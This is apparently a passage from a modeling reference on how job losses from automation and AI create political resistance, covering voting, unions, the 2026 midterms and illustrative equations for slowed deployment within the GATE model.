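Chugunova and colleagues looked for another explanation by surveying 835 Americans in 2021. Each read an article about factory layoffs caused by automation, trade or new management practices. When automation was the cause, 49.5 percent called the layoffs inevitable, compared with 30.3 percent when trade was the cause. Only 6 percent thought the federal government could have prevented layoffs due to automation, while 21 percent thought it could have prevented those due to trade. People who believe the government cannot prevent such layoffs have less reason to vote for candidates who promise to. But the survey did not measure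 whether these beliefs kept anyone from voting.

The findings on radical votes and on turnout are compatible. Suppose 100 people vote and 20 of them choose a radical party. If 10 supporters of other parties stay home at the next election, the radical party's share rises from 20 percent to about 22 percent even though it gains no votes. Exposure to automation could also radicalize some people and discourage others from voting. Vote shares alone would not show the drop in turnout.

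In a simulation, displacement can increase anger and reduce voter participation at the same time, and the outcome depends on who stays home. In a hypothetical group of 200 workers who fear for their jobs, 60 percent vote at first and half favor a limit on AI, giving 60 votes for the limit and 60 against. Later, 70 percent favor the limit but only 40 percent vote. If supporters and opponents are equally likely to vote, the limit now gets 56 votes, with 24 against.

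| Case | Votes for the limit | Votes against | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the job threat | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| After, with both sides equally likely to stay home | 56 | 24 | 32 |
| After, with only supporters voting less | 44 | 36 | 8 |

In both later cases, the limit gets fewer votes than before, even though support for it rises by 20 points. It still gains a lead within the group, but the lead is four times as large if both sides lose voters equally. Chugunova and colleagues' explanation suggests the smaller lead is more likely, because the people who most want protection may also be convinced that no government can provide it. A simulation should therefore separately track how many affected people want a restriction and how many believe that politics can deliver one. A successful ban elsewhere might raise the second number and bring some disillusioned supporters back to the polls.

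The turnout estimates for robots become implausible when applied to much larger job losses. If AI eliminated 10 million jobs and turnout fell in the same proportion, about 22 million fewer people would vote. Layoffs of that size would probably dominate an election campaign, and people might then stop thinking that no government can influence automation.

### Where candidates campaign

Candidates can respond to displaced workers without promising to restrict machines. *Robotization and the Political Response of Politicians* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) counted campaign visits in the 2016 presidential election. A one-standard-deviation increase in a region's exposure to robots led to about 0.8 more visits by Donald Trump in October and 0.45 more in November, compared with monthly averages of 0.8 and 0.3. Hillary Clinton did not visit exposed regions significantly more often.

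The evidence for extra Trump visits is moderate. The October result is significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than usual, and visits over the whole July to November period show no clear effect. The data also cover only one election, and Trump may have had other reasons to visit industrial states.

Trump's speeches in such places often concerned trade. At a metals recycling plant in Pennsylvania in June 2016, he blamed politicians for moving jobs and factories overseas. Chugunova and colleagues also found that regions exposed to robots saw fewer and cheaper political ads on television, and that those ads were more likely to mention jobs together with trade. Displacement by machines may therefore lead to tariffs instead of limits on machines. Chugunova and colleagues point out that tariffs can even speed up automation, because companies that can no longer buy cheap supplies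 abroad have more reason to replace workers at home.

Elected politicians changed their behavior too. In regions with much manufacturing, House members voted more conservatively where exposure to robots was greater. Exposed regions in general tended to have representatives with more extreme records, including some on the left. This gives modelers a reason not to assume that displacement moves every legislature in the same direction.

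### Robots and the strength of unions

Unions register members to vote, donate to candidates and call strikes, so automation that weakens unions could also weaken resistance to further automation. Balcázar (2022), in *Unions and robots*, examined this in US congressional districts between 2004 and 2014. One more robot per 1,000 workers reduced the number of union members by 2.6 percent, or about 700 people. It also reduced workers' campaign contributions and made members of Congress 1.3 or 2 percentage points less likely to vote as unions wanted (the paper's draft gives both figures).

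Balcázar argues that robots reduce the benefit of joining a union even for people who keep their jobs. A strike costs an employer less when machines keep running. Skilled workers become more productive alongside robots, so they lose more pay when they strike. They also gain less from membership because unions tend to narrow the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers. In the data, robots reduced support for unions' positions in Congress mainly by reducing union membership, and much less by causing unemployment.

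However, robots eroded unions only slowly. According to Chugunova and colleagues, the number of US robots grew by about 80,000 in a typical eight-year period, or roughly 0.6 for every 1,000 workers. At Balcázar's rate, that would reduce union membership by less than 2 percent. Unions might therefore enter a rapid AI takeoff with nearly all their members, and membership losses could lag far behind AI deployment.

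Balcázar found no effect on strikes or on public-sector unions. The strike result matters for dockworkers, who can still close a port as long as the terminals need people. The public-sector result may not last, because robots couldn't do most government work, while AI can do some of it. AI might also reverse the effect on skilled workers. If it replaced them instead of making them more productive, they would have more reason to join a union, at least while a strike could hurt their employer.

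A simulation could have displacement first increase organizing capacity and later reduce it. Fear of AI may bring in members before automation begins, as happened with demands for AI clauses in Hollywood, and job losses may reduce membership afterward. Balcázar's data cover only the later decline.

### Votes in places that gained AI jobs

The early evidence on AI and voting concerns hiring. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) uses millions of job advertisements to measure the number of local AI-related vacancies per unemployed person, and compares the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. In counties where this measure was one standard deviation higher, the Democratic vote share rose by 3.4 percentage points. The increase was about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas and 2 points in Democratic strongholds.

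Antoniades and colleagues suggest that moderate voters rewarded the Democratic president for local prosperity, and that AI jobs attracted educated people who tend to vote for Democrats. The size of the effect is a reason for caution. One standard deviation is a change of only about 0.1 percent in the share of AI vacancies, and so few jobs could hardly have changed so many votes directly. Wider growth around AI companies may have changed them, or the counties may have differed in ways the study's controls did not capture.

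If the effect is real, AI could create supporters in some places before it creates opponents in others. A simulation with several regions would need to include both groups. Voters in thriving technology centers might support parties that allow AI, while voters in regions with layoffs might support restriction or stop voting. The study does not show how people vote after AI takes their jobs.

### Opinion before the 2026 elections

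American opinion about AI remained unsettled in early 2026. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that many people fear AI may take their jobs, though a majority seems optimistic about its overall effect. It also finds that answers vary with the wording of the question, so a modeler could get very different results depending on which poll they used to calibrate resistance.

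Differences between the parties were small but may be growing. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) found in a Gallup panel of US workers that 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans used AI frequently at work in the first quarter of 2026. The gap was not statistically significant once they accounted for education. The parties' views of the risk of losing a job to AI did not differ measurably through 2025, but a gap of 4.2 percentage points had appeared by early 2026. If that gap widens, support for restrictions could depend as much on which party governs as on how many people lose their jobs.

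The political economist Andrew Hall argued in May 2026, in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, that this anxiety was not yet a backlash, by which he means voters demanding concrete, punitive policies. In an April 2026 Fox News poll that let people name the country's most important issue in their own words, at most 1 percent named AI. Hall also examined state bills on AI from the previous three years. Most of the bills on labor limited the monitoring of workers or automated decisions about hiring and firing, and none responded to job losses on the scale that AI companies were predicting.

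Hall expects a real backlash if unemployment rises by at least 2 percentage points and people clearly blame AI. He admits the number is arbitrary, but bases it on estimates that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each additional point of unemployment, so 2 points would have been enough to change the winner in 2024. He warns that these estimates come from ordinary recessions, when output and employment fall together, whereas AI could eliminate jobs during a boom. He expects voters to respond to such a shock by demanding bans on AI in particular industries, a right for workers to refuse automation and much higher taxes on AI companies.

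Others saw the backlash as further along. Jasmine Sun, whom Hall quotes, described Americans' hostility to elites turning into anger at AI billionaires. By January, a survey by the pollster David Shor had found that AI was gaining importance faster than any other issue. The bills to keep human drivers in trucks also fit Hall's definition better than he acknowledges, and legislatures passed them before the jobs had disappeared. But they protected one occupation, and Hall is mainly concerned with a movement that would affect the whole economy.

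A reader commenting on the essay raised a different objection, that office and professional workers may react to losing status as much as to losing their jobs, since their work is part of how they see themselves. A backlash could then begin while most of them still had jobs and salaries, so the unemployment rate would not predict it.

### AI in the November 2026 midterms

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centers helped shape several important races in November 2026, when Democrats won control of Congress. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) points to Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, and Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio. Both had appealed to voters' unease about data centers. Their wins can't show how many votes the issue moved, because a national swing toward Democrats carried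 the party to victory that year even in states that had seemed out of its reach.

In an exit poll reported in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. This figure isn't comparable to the 1 percent in Hall's example, because a voter can call many issues major factors but only one the most important. The poll also combined AI with data centers, so a voter angry about an electricity bill would count the same as one afraid of losing a job. Exit poll answers are stated attitudes, and they don't show whether the issue changed anyone's choice of candidate.

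Votes on local ballot measures are better evidence of behavior because people decided directly on a restriction. Measures against data centers passed in most of the places that voted on them. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules and approval requirements. The institute is libertarian and generally skeptical of regulation, but the concentration in one state is a good reason not to treat the results as a national vote. The votes were also about construction, so they don't measure how voters respond to job displacement.

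The AI industry tried to influence the elections through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest, Leading the Future, supported candidates who favored a national framework for AI. A rival network, Public First, wanted stricter rules and had ties to the AI company Anthropic. Sledge tracked their spending in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). According to a summary of his analysis in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), the two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries, but only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races.

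*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans whom AI super PACs supported in November lost. The largest spending was on Senator Darline Graham's race, where a super PAC close to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting her. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. In the spring, industry money had helped defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator known for his proposals to regulate AI, in a House primary. Leading the Future also backed dozens of winners, but most of them had been expected to win.

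Modelers can include the industry's retreat in a simulation. If voters turn against candidates who take AI money, public campaigning could become less effective as opposition rises, and companies might move their money to lobbying that voters don't see. A simulation that gave each dollar of political spending a constant effect would miss this change. The 2026 elections are too few and too mixed with other issues for modelers to estimate its size.

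Some of the winners promised to act. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, called the results an "early tremor" of a larger political upheaval over AI and said Congress should protect jobs, among other things. These are again stated intentions, and a new majority in Congress would still need the president's signature for most restrictions.

### Unemployment as a trigger

Hall's 2-point threshold is easy to put into a simulation, but it can miss job losses because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Suppose 4 million people in a labor force of 100 million are unemployed, and AI then eliminates 5 million jobs. If everyone who loses a job looks for another, unemployment rises from 4 percent to 9 percent, an increase well above the threshold. If 4 million of them leave the labor force instead, 5 million of the remaining 96 million are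 unemployed. The rate then rises only to 5.2 percent, which is too small an increase to trigger the simulated backlash.

This is a practical problem because displaced workers leave the labor force for good in GATE's alternative setting. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute also expected rapid AI progress to raise US unemployment only to about 6 percent in 2030, and labor force participation to fall by more over time, as Hall himself notes. The share of adults with a job, adjusted for retirement as the population ages, would be a better measure of displacement.

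Hall cites research showing that voters judge the economy partly by the experience of friends, neighbors and people like themselves, so he expects a backlash to extend well beyond those who lose their jobs. Chugunova and colleagues also found an effect beyond displaced workers, but it was a fall in turnout. Layoffs may bring a community's other residents to the polls if a candidate offers a restriction on automation that they believe would work, and keep them home otherwise.

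## Equations for resistance that responds to job loss

Riots, contracts, vetoes and elections show the direction of many effects, but a simulation also needs a rule for how job losses in one year change deployment in later years. The four equations below give one illustrative rule, written for this reference. Nobody has tested them against data.

### The four equations

The expression d/dt means "change per year". The first equation describes deployment in the same way as the port example near the beginning:

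da/dt = k(A − a)

A is capability and a is deployment, both as a percentage of all tasks. Each year, companies close a fraction k of the gap between them. The next equation counts the workers who lose their jobs:

dU/dt = e × da/dt − mU

U is the percentage of the workforce that has lost work to AI and not yet found another job. When deployment rises by one percentage point, e percent of the workforce is displaced. A fraction m of the displaced workers find new jobs each year. Their losses then create political pressure, P:

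dP/dt = c × U(t − τ) − δP

U(t − τ) is the level of displacement τ (tau) years ago, so τ is the political lag. Organizing capacity, c, sets how much pressure each percentage point of displacement adds per year, and δ (delta) is the fraction of pressure that fades each year. Finally, pressure slows deployment:

k = k0/(1 + φP)

Here k0 is the speed of deployment without resistance, and φ (phi) sets how strongly pressure reduces it. Companies deploy AI at half of k0 when φP equals 1 and at a quarter of k0 when φP equals 3. Because k never reaches zero, this form of resistance can delay automation but not prevent it.

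Pressure has no natural unit. Doubling c and halving φ leaves the path of deployment unchanged, so only their product can be estimated from data on jobs and machines.

### Three years by hand

Suppose AI can do 50 percent of tasks but does none yet. Let k0 = 0.2, e = 0.5, m = 0.4, c = 1, δ = 0.5 and φ = 0.2, with a political lag of one year. These round numbers were chosen for easy arithmetic. The equations are applied in order each year, so pressure at the end of a year depends on displacement at the end of the previous year.

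In the first year, companies automate 0.2 × 50 = 10 percent of tasks, and 5 percent of workers lose their jobs. No workers were displaced a year earlier, so pressure stays at zero.

In the second year, companies automate another 0.2 × 40 = 8 percent of tasks, for a total of 18 percent. Another 4 percent of workers lose their jobs, but two fifths of those displaced in the first year find work, which leaves 7 percent displaced. Pressure rises to 5 because 5 percent of workers were displaced a year earlier, and k falls to 0.2/(1 + 0.2 × 5) = 0.1.

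In the third year, companies automate only 0.1 × 32 = 3.2 percent of tasks, so deployment reaches 21.2 percent instead of the 24.4 percent it would have reached without resistance. Pressure falls by half and then rises by 7, to 5 − 2.5 + 7 = 9.5.

| Year | k during the year | Deployment at year's end | Displaced workers | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 18.0% | 7.0% | 5.0 |
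| 3 | 0.10 | 21.2% | 5.8% | 9.5 |
| 4 | 0.069 | 23.2% | 4.5% | 10.6 |
| 5 | 0.064 | 24.9% | 3.5% | 9.7 |

Pressure peaks in the fourth year, two years after displacement does. An economist who compared each year's restrictions with that year's displacement would see restrictions tighten while displacement fell, and might wrongly conclude that displacement had not caused the restrictions.

### Other forms of restriction

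A modeler can represent protected tasks, such as operating a crane or driving a truck, as a ceiling on deployment:

a ≤ 1 − s

where s is the protected share of tasks and rises with pressure. It should probably rise along an S-shaped curve, because legislators may ignore a few complaints and then respond quickly once many voters share them. *When Simple is Enough, Binary Models Capture Social Complexity* (2025), a study that combines models of opinion and climate, uses such a curve for the public's response to warming. The study's curve is nearly flat at low temperatures, steepest around a threshold and nearly flat again above it.

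A ceiling of 1 − s implies that protected tasks are the last ones AI learns to do. If s is 10 percent, the ceiling has no effect until capability passes 90 percent, but a protected task such as truck driving may become automatable long before that. If protected tasks are spread evenly from the easiest to the hardest, the ceiling should be A(1 − s). With s still at 10 percent and capability at 50 percent, deployment then stops at 45 percent. A modeler also has to decide whether a new ceiling below current deployment removes existing machines or only prevents more from being added, since a law may do either.

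Royalties, severance and fees for synthetic performers raise the cost of replacing a worker. A company switches to a machine when

r + x < w

where r is the yearly cost of a machine that does one person's work, x is the yearly charge for using it and w is the wage. As noted earlier, a fixed charge delays the switch by less when machines improve faster. In a simulation, x would rise with pressure, which could offset this. Once x reaches the full wage, the charge works as a ban.

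Refusals of data centers slow the growth of capability, so they belong in the equation for A, not the one for k. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold each year, with equal contributions from hardware and software, and each tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points to capability. Hardware then grows about 3.2-fold a year. If refusals reduce this to about 1.8-fold, capability rises by 15 points a year instead of 20. Job loss should be only a minor cause of these refusals.

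Energy researchers have studied a similar problem. *Modelling Socio-Environmental Sensitivities* describes scenarios from the UK Energy Research Centre in which public objections to some technologies change which ones the country can use, and so reshape the whole energy system. A simulation of AI should likewise let developers look for other sites or power sources when one is refused.

Restrictions may also outlast the pressure that produced them. To represent laws that nobody repeals, a modeler can replace P in the last equation with the highest value P has reached so far. In the example, k would then stay at 0.064 even after every displaced worker had found a job. This version suits laws without an end date better than union contracts, which both sides renegotiate every few years.

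### Fear, organizing capacity and compensation

The third equation makes workers wait for job losses before they react, but screenwriters and dockworkers won restrictions beforehand. A modeler can represent their fear by replacing U with

F = e(A − a)

F is the percentage of the workforce that would lose work if companies used AI for everything it can do. In the example, F is 25 percent at the start, before anyone has lost a job. Workers may not expect all of these losses, so the modeler would multiply F by the fraction that workers do expect.

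Chueri and Törnberg support this change in timing. They argue that political economists usually start with job losses and ask how governments compensate the losers, while parliaments are debating how far to restrict AI before its effects on work are clear. They also note that AI can reduce workers' power without displacing them, for instance when software monitors them. In that case, pressure should depend partly on deployment itself.

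When a restriction slows layoffs, U falls and the pressure that comes from job loss starts to fade. But slower deployment also leaves a wider gap between A and a, so F stays high and fear gives workers a continuing reason to defend the restriction. Modeling resistance with fear suits an occupation whose members can see a particular machine coming, while modeling it with past displacement suits workers who learn about AI's effects only when layoffs begin.

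Job losses may also weaken the unions that organize resistance. One way to include this is

c = c0 × exp(−U/H)

where c0 is organizing capacity before any job losses and H is the level of displacement at which c × U peaks. Beyond H, further job losses produce less new pressure because workers lose their ability to organize faster than their number grows.

Studies of robots give a rough value for H. Balcázar's estimate for union membership, combined with Acemoglu and Restrepo's figure of about 6 lost jobs per robot, links displacement of 0.6 percent of workers to a 2.6 percent fall in membership, which implies that H is about 23 percent. At 5 percent displacement, c would be about a fifth below its starting value. This calculation extrapolates far beyond the data, and membership also fell among workers who kept their jobs. The variant fits resistance through unions better than through elections,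 since displaced workers can still vote.

For compensation, the modeler can reduce the pressure that each displaced worker creates:

dP/dt = c × U(t − τ) × (1 − θR) − δP

R is the fraction of lost pay that workers receive as compensation, and θ (theta) measures how much this compensation reduces their opposition. If θ is 1, full compensation (R = 1) prevents any new pressure, while if θ is 0, compensation has no effect.

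The right value of θ probably depends on the kind of payment. West Coast dockworkers accepted machines in 1960 in return for a fund, which suggests a high θ when a union negotiates the terms. General welfare benefits may have much less effect. *What is Work For?* cites a 2019 study by Gingrich in which transfers and generous welfare did not appear to reduce the political backlash against earlier technologies. In the paper's own survey, workers who valued their jobs mainly for companionship or status favored redistribution more when they expected AI to replace them, but the association was small. A modeler could start with θ near zero for existing benefits and use a higher value for a deal that workers have approved.

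According to *The AI Layoff Trap*, a universal basic income raises living standards but leaves companies' incentive to automate unchanged. In the equations, compensation payments should therefore affect pressure rather than that incentive, unless the employer has to pay them for each worker it replaces.

### Models that already include a reaction

Some economic models include a reaction to job loss that speeds up automation. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), displaced workers spend less, which reduces companies' profit margins, and companies respond by adopting AI faster. Labor's share of income does not fall if new tasks for people appear fast enough, but it falls to zero in finite time if AI improves too quickly for new tasks to keep up and governments do not intervene.

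A modeler could combine this reaction with political resistance:

k = k0 × (1 + ηU)/(1 + φP)

where η (eta) measures how much displacement speeds adoption. Companies would feel weak demand before a law or contract could take effect. Job losses might therefore speed up deployment at first and slow it later.

Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, model a reaction that is political but does not concern jobs. They study public trust in AI that governments use for decisions such as allocating welfare services. People influence each other's trust, and controversies reduce it. If everyone is alike, the equations simplify to

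T(next) = hT + (1 − h)T1 − bS

M(next) = γM + αT + βS

S(next) = μ + M(next)

T is trust, T1 is its initial level, h is the weight people give to others' opinions, and b is how much controversy reduces trust. S is the perceived intensity of controversy. M is the accumulated memory of past events, and γ (gamma) is the fraction of it that carries over to the next period. The parameter β (beta) sets how much one controversy contributes to the next, α (alpha) sets the effect of trust on controversy, and μ (mu) is a constant background level.

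In the simulations, trust recovers from a disturbance as long as γ + β is less than about 1. With γ at 0.5, a disturbance dies out when β is 0.4 but grows without limit once β passes about 0.5. Whether the system recovers or collapses depends on these parameters and not on the current level of trust, so a single scandal can't move it from recovery to collapse. A public with high trust can therefore be closer to collapse than a distrustful one.

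Lai and colleagues have not calibrated the model. They also assume that higher trust leads to more controversy because people pay more attention when a trusted system fails, and they call this a modeling choice. The larger gap for a growth simulation is that the model has no variable for deployment, so controversy never reduces the use of AI.

Their idea that controversies feed each other could still improve the pressure equation. One successful strike may encourage another even if no more jobs disappear. If existing pressure creates new pressure at the rate σ (sigma), the fading term becomes (δ − σ)P. With δ at 0.5 and σ at 0, pressure halves in about 1.4 years once displacement ends. Raising σ to 0.4 extends this to almost 7 years. If σ exceeds δ, pressure grows even without further job losses, so the model would need an upper limit.

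Climate researchers have gone further in connecting public opinion to policy. *Charting pathways to climate change mitigation in a coupled socio-climate model* explains that climate projections usually take the path of emissions as given, although emissions depend on how people respond to warming. *Incorporating human behaviour into Earth system modelling* (Beckage, Moore and Lacasse, 2022) reviews an emerging class of "social climate models" that calculate this response.

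In *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*, Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022) divide the public into people who support climate policy, oppose it or are neutral. People move between these groups as they observe the weather and the opinions of others. Policy is a separate variable, expressed as an effective carbon price, and it changes with the balance of opinion. A parameter for status quo bias sets how large a majority is needed to change policy. Past policy can also make later changes easier or harder by creating new interest groups or provoking old ones.

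This structure would help represent resistance to AI. The four equations use P for both public anger and the restrictions it produces, but anger can disappear while a law remains. A modeler could use separate variables for pressure and restrictions, and let restrictions change only when pressure passes a threshold. The model could then include both protected workers defending a restriction and AI companies lobbying harder against it.

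Moore and colleagues also allow for people who judge the weather against the past eight years rather than a fixed standard. Workers might similarly get used to high displacement. Pressure would then depend on how far U exceeded its recent average, and a sudden loss of jobs would provoke more resistance than the same loss spread over decades.

The climate model is easier to constrain with data than a model of AI and jobs would be, because warming and climate policy have a long history. Even so, the researchers partly constrained the parameters with past observations and simulated 100,000 futures instead of relying on a single best estimate. These futures fell into five clusters, with warming between 1.8 °C and 3.6 °C by 2100. Frances Moore, the lead author, said in UC Davis' *How Politics, Society and Tech Shape the Path of Climate Change* that small changes in variables such as the political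 system's responsiveness can sometimes drastically alter emissions. A simulation of resistance to AI might be just as sensitive to such changes.

### Evidence for each parameter

A modeler does not always need a separate value for every parameter. Suppose capability rises by g percentage points a year, and deployment eventually rises at the same rate. Displacement then settles at eg/m and pressure at ceg/(mδ), so deployment trails capability by

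(1/k0) × [1 + φceg/(mδ)] years

At the values in the example, with g = 2, displacement settles at 2.5 percent, pressure at 5 and k at 0.1. Deployment trails by 10 years, compared with 5 years without resistance. The political lag has no effect here because displacement is the same every year, but it matters whenever the pace of AI changes. The other resistance parameters affect the result only through the combination φce/(mδ), which researchers could estimate directly by comparing adoption in many places with different rates of job loss.

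| Parameter | Evidence that could set it | Range to test |
|---|---|---|
| k0, speed without resistance | Adoption of profitable technologies where nobody resisted | 0.02 to 1 per year |
| e, displacement per task | Records of tasks and jobs at the same companies | 0 to 1 |
| m, re-employment | Surveys that follow laid-off workers for years | From 0 to almost immediate re-employment; AI layoffs so far don't support a narrower range |
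| c and φ together | Job losses and later adoption in many comparable places | φP of about 0.4 after the Swing riots; one case can't establish a range |
| τ, political lag | Dates of job threats, contracts and laws | 1.9 to 3.4 years on average for union contracts; no single range for laws |
| δ, fading | How long restrictions remain in force | 0 for permanent laws; 0.17 to 0.25 if they last four to six years |

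The range for k0 is wide because past technologies may be a poor guide to AI. Comin and Hobijn found that countries took an average of 47 years to adopt a technology, which gives a k0 of about 0.02 if a modeler treats that figure as the average delay. Davidson's definition of tasks that AI can readily perform allows one year for adoption, which gives a k0 of about 1. Historical delays may already include the effect of resistance, so adding resistance to a model that uses the low value could count it twice.

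At e's upper limit of 1, automating a tenth of tasks displaces a tenth of workers. The value is lower if companies transfer workers or increase production. Layoff announcements alone can't narrow the range. *The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) cites figures showing that US layoffs attributed to AI rose from 4,247 in 2023 to 54,836 in 2025. The 2025 figure is only about 0.03 percent of the US workforce, and the announcements don't include how many tasks AI took over. Employers may also blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

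Estimates of jobs lost per robot also vary. Kandasamy cites a finding that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowers the share of people with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points. If 60 percent of people work, that is roughly 3 jobs lost per robot, half the 6 used to estimate H.

Displaced workers can still earn less than before after they find new jobs. Kandasamy cites earlier research which found that those with mid-level skills had not recovered their old earnings a decade later. A worker who moves from an office to a lower-paid shop job no longer counts in U but may still want automation restricted. The value of m should also fall as AI takes over the jobs that displaced workers might move to.

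The Swing riots, one of the best-documented revolts against machines, can be used to check the size of φP. If slower adoption explains why parishes with attacks ended up with fewer labor-saving machines, the 42 percent gap implies that φP was about 0.42 there. Resistance in the worked example is much stronger, with φP reaching 2.1, about five times the estimate for the riots.

When workers act before jobs are lost, as the screenwriters did, a lag measured from the job losses would be negative. The fear variant should therefore measure τ from when workers recognize the threat to when a restriction takes effect. Bans on driverless vehicles don't provide a typical lag for laws, because several passed legislatures quickly but were then vetoed.

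Shifts in public opinion fade much faster than restrictions do. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a politician's statement no longer affected policy preferences after about two months, while film and port contracts last four to six years. The table's range for δ applies to restrictions, so a model with separate equations for anger and restrictions would need a much higher δ for anger.

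Fitting these parameters to a few famous disputes would exaggerate resistance, because disputes usually become famous when workers fight hard or win. Suppose 100 occupations face the same threat from AI, and workers in 5 win restrictions that halve k. A modeler who studied only those 5 would conclude that the threat reduces k by 50 percent, but the average reduction across all 100 occupations is 2.5 percent.

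Researchers could avoid this by choosing occupations according to their exposure to AI before looking at how workers responded. The sample would then include workers who did nothing and bills that failed. Researchers could also fit the equations to some cases and test the predictions on the rest, because a model with so many uncertain parameters could match a handful of strikes and still predict the next one badly.

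### Attaching the equations to GATE

The fraction of tasks that AI can do is f(t) in *GATE* and A in the four equations. To add the resistance block, a modeler would replace f(t) with deployment, a, in the equation for output and in the rule that keeps digital workers off tasks AI can't do. Capability would still depend on training, so AI could learn to do tasks that companies were not yet using it for. The simulation would also have to store pressure, current displacement and enough past values of displacement to cover the political lag.

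Neither of the labor settings in *GATE* suits the displacement equation. If workers change tasks immediately, U stays at zero and resistance never begins. If they never change tasks, m is zero. The developers hope to add intermediate cases but warn that these would complicate the planner's decisions, because where people should work depends on which tasks AI will automate next. A simpler option is to calculate U separately and use it only to determine political pressure. The block would then run, but the output calculation would still leave out the time workers spend unemployed.

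*GATE* advances one year at a time, so it would need shorter steps to represent a seven-month arbitration procedure. When it assigns digital workers, it divides tasks into 20 groups of 5 percent each, so a rule protecting a small occupation would cover only part of a group.

Sudden political thresholds would make the model harder to solve. The solver starts with a guess for the planner's decisions and improves it in small steps, checking how each decision affects total well-being. If a ban takes effect the moment displacement passes 2 percent, a tiny change in investment can cause a large jump in output, and the solver may not find the best plan. Epoch AI already warns that some settings make the model's predictions unreliable for similar reasons, and recommends changing parameters slightly to see whether the results jump. A smooth S-shaped response would be easier to solve.

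The planner in *GATE* would foresee that rapid displacement leads to restrictions, and this would change what it builds. Suppose a data center costs 100 and produces benefits of 30 a year for five years. Without resistance, it returns 150. If displacement leads to a restriction that halves its use after the first year, it returns 30 + 4 × 15 = 90, so the planner would not build it. A planner that expected no restriction would build it and lose 10. (The example ignores the lower value of future benefits.)

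The planner might slow automation down or rush to finish it before a ban. If people resisted because they feared future job loss, better AI would provoke resistance even if it weren't deployed, so the planner might invest less in research.

Real companies have less reason to limit automation. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, competing firms automate even when they all know that their layoffs will reduce demand for everyone's products. Automation is the best choice for each firm whatever the others do, so a voluntary agreement to slow down would not hold. Firms would have the same incentive to keep automating if the shared harm were a political backlash.

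A modeler could represent such firms with the two-step method that *GATE* uses for its R&D wedge. First, the solver finds the best investment plan assuming there is no resistance. The simulation then follows this plan with the resistance equations turned on. The plan remains affordable when restrictions reduce output, because it sets investment as a share of output rather than a fixed amount. However, investors in this version never learn, so they would keep building data centers at the planned rate for decades after restrictions had left many of them idle.

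Letting investors make a new plan every year would be more realistic but would take much more computing time. Running the simulation twice, once with full foresight and once with none, would take less. The difference between the two runs would measure how much investors' expectations matter, separately from the restrictions.

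## Does resistance that responds to job loss slow takeoff more than a fixed friction?

The answer depends on how modelers match the two. They can set a fixed friction to cause any delay, so the comparison is fair only if both kinds of resistance cause the same delay under some agreed conditions. The obvious conditions to use are those of the recent past, when automation was slow, because most of the data come from that period.

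### Two frictions with the same starting delay

The simplest form of feedback leaves out the separate equations for displacement and pressure and lets the speed of deployment itself reduce k:

k = k0/(1 + φ × da/dt)

Deployment, a, is a share between 0 and 1, so 2 percentage points a year is 0.02. As illustrative values, k0 is 0.25 a year and φ is 20. If capability and deployment both grow by 2 points a year, k is 0.25/(1 + 20 × 0.02), or 0.179, and deployment trails capability by 1/k, or 5.6 years. A fixed k of 0.179 gives the same lag, so an economist with data only from this period could not tell resistance that responds to job loss from a fixed friction.

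Feedback from job loss slows automation more than the fixed friction does when AI improves quickly, and less when it improves slowly. If capability grows steadily by 10 points a year, k with feedback falls to 0.25/3 and the lag rises to 12 years. If capability grows by only 1 point a year, the lag with feedback is 4.8 years. The fixed friction gives a lag of 5.6 years at either speed.

The 12-year lag is a limit that a real takeoff would not reach. If capability grows 10 percentage points a year, that lag requires a gap of 120 points between capability and deployment, but the gap cannot exceed 100. Starting from zero, capability would reach 100 percent after ten years. AI would then perform 42 percent of tasks with feedback, 5.8 years behind capability, and 53 percent with the fixed friction, 4.7 years behind. Deployment would reach 90 percent after 22.2 years with feedback and 18.6 years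 with the fixed friction. This 3.6-year difference is a little over half of what the steady lags suggest.

The answer changes if the modeler matches the two kinds of resistance at a different speed of AI progress. If the fixed friction were fitted to a period when capability grew by 10 points a year, it would produce a 12-year lag at every speed. Resistance that responds to job loss would then slow takeoff less than the fixed friction whenever capability grew by less than 10 points a year.

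### A sudden jump in capability

Capability might also leap ahead of deployment, for example when a new system turns out to be able to do half of all tasks that people still perform. Suppose the gap jumps to 50 points and capability then stays where it is. With feedback, the initial speed of deployment, v, solves

v × (1 + 20v) = 0.25 × 0.5

which gives 5.8 points a year. The fixed friction gives 0.179 × 50, or 8.9 points.

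| Kind of resistance | Initial speed, points a year | Years until the gap is 5 points | Years until the gap is half a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed friction | 8.9 | 12.9 | 25.8 |
| Feedback from the speed of deployment | 5.8 | 14.5 | 24.5 |
| Feedback from the gap (fear) | 4.5 | 15.6 | 25.5 |
| Feedback from speed, restrictions never repealed | 5.8 | 19.9 | 39.8 |

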